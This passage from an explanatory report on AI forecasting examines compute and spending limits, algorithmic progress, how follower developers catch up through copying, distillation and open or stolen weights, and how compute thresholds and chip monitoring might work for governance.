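| 1.5x | Slows to 1.7x | 3.8x | 49% |
| No growth | Continues at 3x | 4.5x | 54% |
| No growth | Slows to 1.3x | 1.9x | 24% |

Progress would continue in every row, but in the last row, what now takes one year would take over four. The percentages are more reliable than the level. At 15.6x a year, the index should rise by about 18 points annually, but it has risen by 14, so at least one of the three trends is probably slower than assumed.

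Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If the earlier trend continued, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that milestone in 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the milestone comes later and more of the time before it falls in the slowdown.

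The model assumes that AI systems doing research will not accelerate progress, so its forecast is not evidence against such acceleration. Its evidence that time horizons rise steadily with training compute comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the gains level off slightly at the highest levels of compute. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version with human researchers, in which algorithms improve faster than in their main forecast if compute growth slows but hiring does not.

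### The limit of total capital spending

Leading developers have increased their compute quickly partly because they started with a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

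If two companies have 20% of the total and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches over 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total does. They would slow sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded in the same way.

Keeping up 4x growth would then require total capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI starts from about $1 trillion in 2027, so doubling would bring spending to $8 trillion by 2030, or 7% to 8% of the world's current output. On a steady path, with chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to grow about 3.1x annually, to roughly $29 trillion in 2030. That is implausible unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

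The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If spending on frontier training runs slowed to that rate, progress would continue at 74% of its current speed, provided algorithms kept improving 3x a year. Even if spending stayed flat, developers' total compute would keep growing as they added better chips to those they already had. They could also move compute from experiments to the final training run, but only once. OpenAI could raise the final run's share of its compute from an estimated 10% to 50%, making the run five times as large but leaving less compute for other research.

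Revenue from AI may also pay for more chips and so delay the limit. However, local opposition is another constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### An earlier forecast of diminishing returns

People have expected high costs to slow AI before. An undated report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how much better AI would become at writing programs if the only change were more spending on training. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of correct programs from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise it to about 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. The report also mentions early signs that growth in the compute used for the largest models was slowing.

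That slowdown did not last, and both training compute and the record training cost kept rising steeply. OpenAI's total spending on compute kept growing even when GPT-5 used a smaller training run, which could have looked like the expected turning point.

The performance forecast was already out of date when CSET published it. Record scores exceeded all the projected numbers because users had found better ways of applying existing models, whereas the projection held methods fixed and varied only the budget. The same budget buys more performance every year, so a forecast in dollars needs a date, or it will soon be too pessimistic.

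CSET was right that returns diminish when only money changes, and it acknowledged that small improvements might still justify the cost, as investors evidently believed. One failed expectation doesn't show that later ones will fail, and the limits Epoch AI describes are much closer to the size of the whole economy. Those forecasts mostly concern the years after 2027, so nobody can check them yet.

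### How cheap discoveries change a forecast

Someone who believes that small teams can still find large improvements should be less certain about dates. Suppose a future system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as today's best. The wait depends on both spending and algorithms, with hardware improving 1.49x a year throughout:

| Algorithmic progress a year | Wait if spending grows 3.5x a year | Wait if spending grows 1.5x a year |
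|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 4.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 3x | 3.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 10x | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |

A forecaster who is sure of the 3x rate expects a wait of 3.3 to 4.8 years. One who thinks discoveries could make the rate anything from 1.6x to 10x has to allow for 2.3 to 7.2 years. The wait could be longer as well as shorter because cheap discoveries might run out.

Spending also becomes a weaker guide to when the system will arrive, and an observer who watches only budgets and chip orders would miss most of what determines the date. Slower spending growth delays the system by almost three years at 1.6x, but by about eight months at 10x.

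A single discovery would have to be very large to matter this much. If spending grows 1.5x and algorithms improve 3x a year, a twofold saving like Muon's brings the date forward by about four months. A hundredfold saving would bring it forward by 2.4 years, but no small-team discovery on record seems to have saved that much on the hardware of its day.

Compute may also limit how much a discovery improves capability. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing. Doubling T raises it to 400. A small team could then find the right method years early, but the method would improve capability only once somebody paid for a large enough training run. Spending would remain a good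 predictor of when the capability arrived, even if the discovery had cost almost nothing.

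## Who can build advanced systems

A capability that needs a large training run arrives once somebody can pay for that run. Fewer organisations can afford frontier runs as their cost rises, but more can reach the same capability later as the cost of achieving it falls. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on a training run and never raises that budget. If the newest run costs $100 million today and the price rises 3.4x a year, the company can afford frontier runs for just under two years. After that it falls behind, although the models it can build keep improving as the cost of a given capability falls.

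The table shows how long smaller developers have to wait before they can match today's $100 million system on a fixed budget. It uses two rates of cost decline, 4.47x a year from the first section's worked example and 2.6x a year from the GPT-2 re-runs.

| Budget for one run | Wait at 4.47x a year | Wait at 2.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| $1 million | 3.1 years | 4.8 years |
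| $10,000 | 6.2 years | 9.6 years |

Pilz and colleagues explain the pattern with three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. Better chips and algorithms first let the large investor train a model with a new capability. Further improvements bring that capability within reach of the company and eventually the individual, which they call the access effect. The same improvements also let the large investor train a better model, so it keeps its lead as the older capability spreads. They call this the performance effect.

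This version holds every budget constant, but the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and stopped publishing many of their methods, both of which widen the gap. The gap narrows on tasks where further improvement has little use. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget buys almost nothing there. In financial trading, a tiny advantage over a rival can be worth a great deal.

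### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on this with two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a model. One never spends more. The other raises its spending about 3.6x a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4x a year and algorithms that improve 2.8x, so effective compute grows 3.9x a year on the fixed budget and 14x on the growing one. Prediction error follows a scaling law:

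L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute, which starts at 10^20 operations, and 1.7 is the minimum error for any model. The table gives the error above that minimum.

| Years | Growing budget | Error, growing budget | Error, fixed budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.249 | 0.450 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.110 | 0.295 | 0.185 |
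| 10 | $340 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the big spender has little error left to remove. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. The budgets in the lower rows don't stay realistic for long, since by year 20 a single run would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. But Gundlach and colleagues find that slowing or stopping the growth in spending after five years changes the gap very little, so the leader's advantage still shrinks.

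In the same model, the developer with $1,000 falls further behind the leader in time each year, even as the difference in error becomes tiny. It reaches the leader's year-5 level in year 9.7, a delay of 4.7 years, and the leader's year-10 level in year 19.3, a delay of 9.3 years.

So whether the small developer catches up depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, proves this more generally. The gap always closes in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does. Without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

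They use the example of a long task with independent steps, where one mistake ruins the whole task. A model with an error rate of ε per step has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. The error rates below are made up.

| | Error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, early | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, early | 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 steps |
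| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.02% | 99.8% | 3,465 steps |

On the short task, the leader's advantage falls from almost five percentage points to less than one. Measured in task length, it grows from 69 steps to nearly 2,800. Customers who check an agent's work every few minutes will eventually have no reason to pay for the leader's model, but it will still be worth paying for if they want an agent to finish a month-long project. Fogelson and colleagues expect some fields to become concentrated and others to open up, which seems more plausible than every field going the same way.

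The early evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were closing in on the best models at any price. But when they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training costs, which they didn't have, the gap looked constant or even wider. The ability to use advanced models may spread faster than the ability to train them. When running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times larger, which by the usual scaling rules takes about 100 times as much compute to train.

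### How long followers take

The best-funded developers behind the frontier have far more than $1,000, and many of them publish their models' weights, so outsiders can measure the delay directly. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months, or 8 points, on its capabilities index. In October 2025, it estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

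Four months may be too short an estimate of the gap. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, and at that rate a rise of 8 points takes almost seven months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scores 151.6, still below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released five months earlier. The interval around each score is more than 10 points wide, so comparing a single pair of models is weak evidence. According to the forum post *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference could come from hosting companies that run open models badly.

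The delay also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By that June, the best closed model had scored 60.

Open-weight models are further behind on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

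In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a home computer with a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of the finding on Longterm Wiki. The real delay was probably somewhat longer, because developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI had not listed a newer estimate by late November 2026.

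A delay of about a year still looks right for 2026, based on a rough check using Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, appeared in February and scores 144.9, close to the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, which was then ten months old. When compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, a model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. However, compression can lower a model's score, and the hosted version may differ from a version that people can download.

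These delays show when outsiders can use a capability, but much less about who can build it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5. GPT-5 scores slightly higher and came out less than six months earlier. At the chip speed and rental price in DeepSeek-V3's accounts, Kimi K2.5's final training run would cost about $9 million. If final runs take 12% to 23% of Moonshot's research compute, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total research compute for the model would cost $40 million to $75 million. Many companies could raise that much, but very few university laboratories could.

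### Copying a method

The oldest way to catch up cheaply is to work out what the leader did from publications, rumours and staff who change jobs. Academics came close to AlphaFold 2's performance within seven months, despite having limited public information about how DeepMind had built it. After OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took ten times as many.

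AlphaFold is a fairly weak precedent for large language models, because systems like it need much less compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the first version took only about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. The academics mainly had to solve a scientific problem, whereas a company copying a frontier language model also needs a large cluster.

Copying takes time even when the method is known. A rival that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Leading developers can also copy others by reading academic papers and studying open-weight models, and they can pay more for staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Because knowledge moves in both directions, a follower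 gains less on the leader than its speed of copying would suggest.

### Distillation and the $50 reasoning model

Distillation favours followers more clearly, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also takes little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs.

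The amount of compute that distillation saves is uncertain. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. OpenAI's smaller models also suggest a severalfold saving. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

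How much ability a small distilled model loses depends on the test. On AIME problems, R1 scores 79.8%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it scores only 28.9%. The smaller model scores 83.9% on the easier MATH test, so distillation can seem to lose almost no ability when judged on a single benchmark.

Two projects from early 2025 became well known for training reasoning models for under $50. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by training an existing Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour, and press reports put the cost at under $50. The training raised the model's AIME score from 27% to 50%, and making it reason for longer raised the score to 57%. TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, used reinforcement learning instead of another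 model's solutions. For under $30, the team trained a small Qwen model to solve Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

Neither price includes the cost of training the model that the researchers started from. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. The estimates of that cost in the table use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. They assume H100s that cost $3 an hour and run at 40% of peak speed.

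| Project | Base model | Cost of the added training | Estimated cost of training the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 32 billion parameters | Under $50 | $7 million |
| TinyZero | 3 billion parameters | Under $30 | $700,000 |

On these figures, the base model accounts for more than 99.99% of the computing in both cases. The right-hand column still leaves out Alibaba's experiments and data and, for s1, the cost of building Gemini.

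The results depended on the base model. Pan found that a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters guessed an answer and stopped, while models with at least 1.5 billion learned to check and revise their attempts. The two projects show that adding a reasoning skill to a good model can be very cheap. Building the model itself costs many thousands of times more, although the projects are often cited as evidence that this is cheap too.

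### Published and stolen weights

Obtaining a finished model's weights is quicker than copying or distillation. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so thieves could take in one operation what cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

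This route depends on a few companies' decisions as well as on cost. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and has since moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. If the main Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the four-month delay would grow quickly even if training became no more expensive.

### Can followers close a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for a difference of that size. It expects copied methods to help leaders and followers alike, and distillation to narrow the gap by a factor of several, but not ten. Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a big algorithmic breakthrough that could do more.

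This estimate fits the measured delays quite well. If compute grows 5x and algorithms improve 3x each year, the frontier's effective compute grows 15x a year, and a tenfold deficit equals about ten months of progress. If distillation cuts the deficit by a factor of three to five, the delay falls to three to five months. The match may be partly luck, because the estimate is for companies' total budgets while the growth rate is for single training runs.

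The compute gap could change. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. But Chinese developers can rent foreign computers, smuggle chips or eventually use better domestic ones. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure after that. Leading developers may also pull ahead by using their best models for their own research.

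### What happens to compute thresholds

Governments don't entirely control who benefits from catching up. In a talk titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, like the 2025 paper, Thompson includes both developing countries and cybercriminals among those who would get better tools. Governments have tried to keep track of the most capable models by applying rules to those trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the thresholds as 10^26 operations in the US and 10^25 in the EU.

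Algorithmic progress weakens any such number. The table takes a capability that needs 10^26 operations today and shows when it would need 10^25, and when eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could train a model with that capability in a month. It gives results for the familiar threefold rate of progress, Epoch AI's sixfold estimate and the disputed 60-fold rate.

| Yearly fall in compute | Below 10^25 operations | Within reach of eight H100s |
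|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 60x | 7 months | 2.3 years |

The bottom row is doubtful because a rate of 60x gave absurd results for GPT-4. But better chips would shorten all the waits in the right-hand column, and even nine years is not long for an international treaty.

Barnett considers a treaty that would ban training runs above a threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track newly made chips. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters. If one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks monitoring would probably become infeasible. *Distributed training*, in which many separate clusters work on one model over a network, could cause the same problem sooner. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now and,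 if they impose such a ban, to restrict some AI research too.

Governments can revise the threshold, but how well this works depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the newest systems, it should rise with frontier compute, and few companies would ever be affected. Stopping a particular capability from spreading requires lowering the threshold as the compute needed for that capability falls. If that compute fell threefold a year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024. Inspectors would then have to check many ordinary commercial models.

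Scher and Thiergart think verification is feasible if governments really want it, though most of the technology needs years of development. One of their more promising ideas is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still send text answers to customers, but could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing a company's code. Better algorithms would weaken this protection too, since a developer could eventually do dangerous training within a single group.

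Pilz and colleagues put more weight on the time before other developers catch up. Large developers usually discover a dangerous capability first, so they can use that time to warn governments and apply their stronger models to defence. They might, for example, find and fix software faults before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence, as may be true in biology.

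Having the better model first also helps defenders only if people install the fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Six or seven months is enough time to repair a browser, but probably not to replace old software in hospitals or power stations.

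Running a model at scale still takes a lot of hardware. Someone with a few GPUs can run a stolen model but cannot run a million copies of it to attack a million targets, so control over large data centres would limit the damage. It would do little to prevent harm from a single answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to laboratory equipment.
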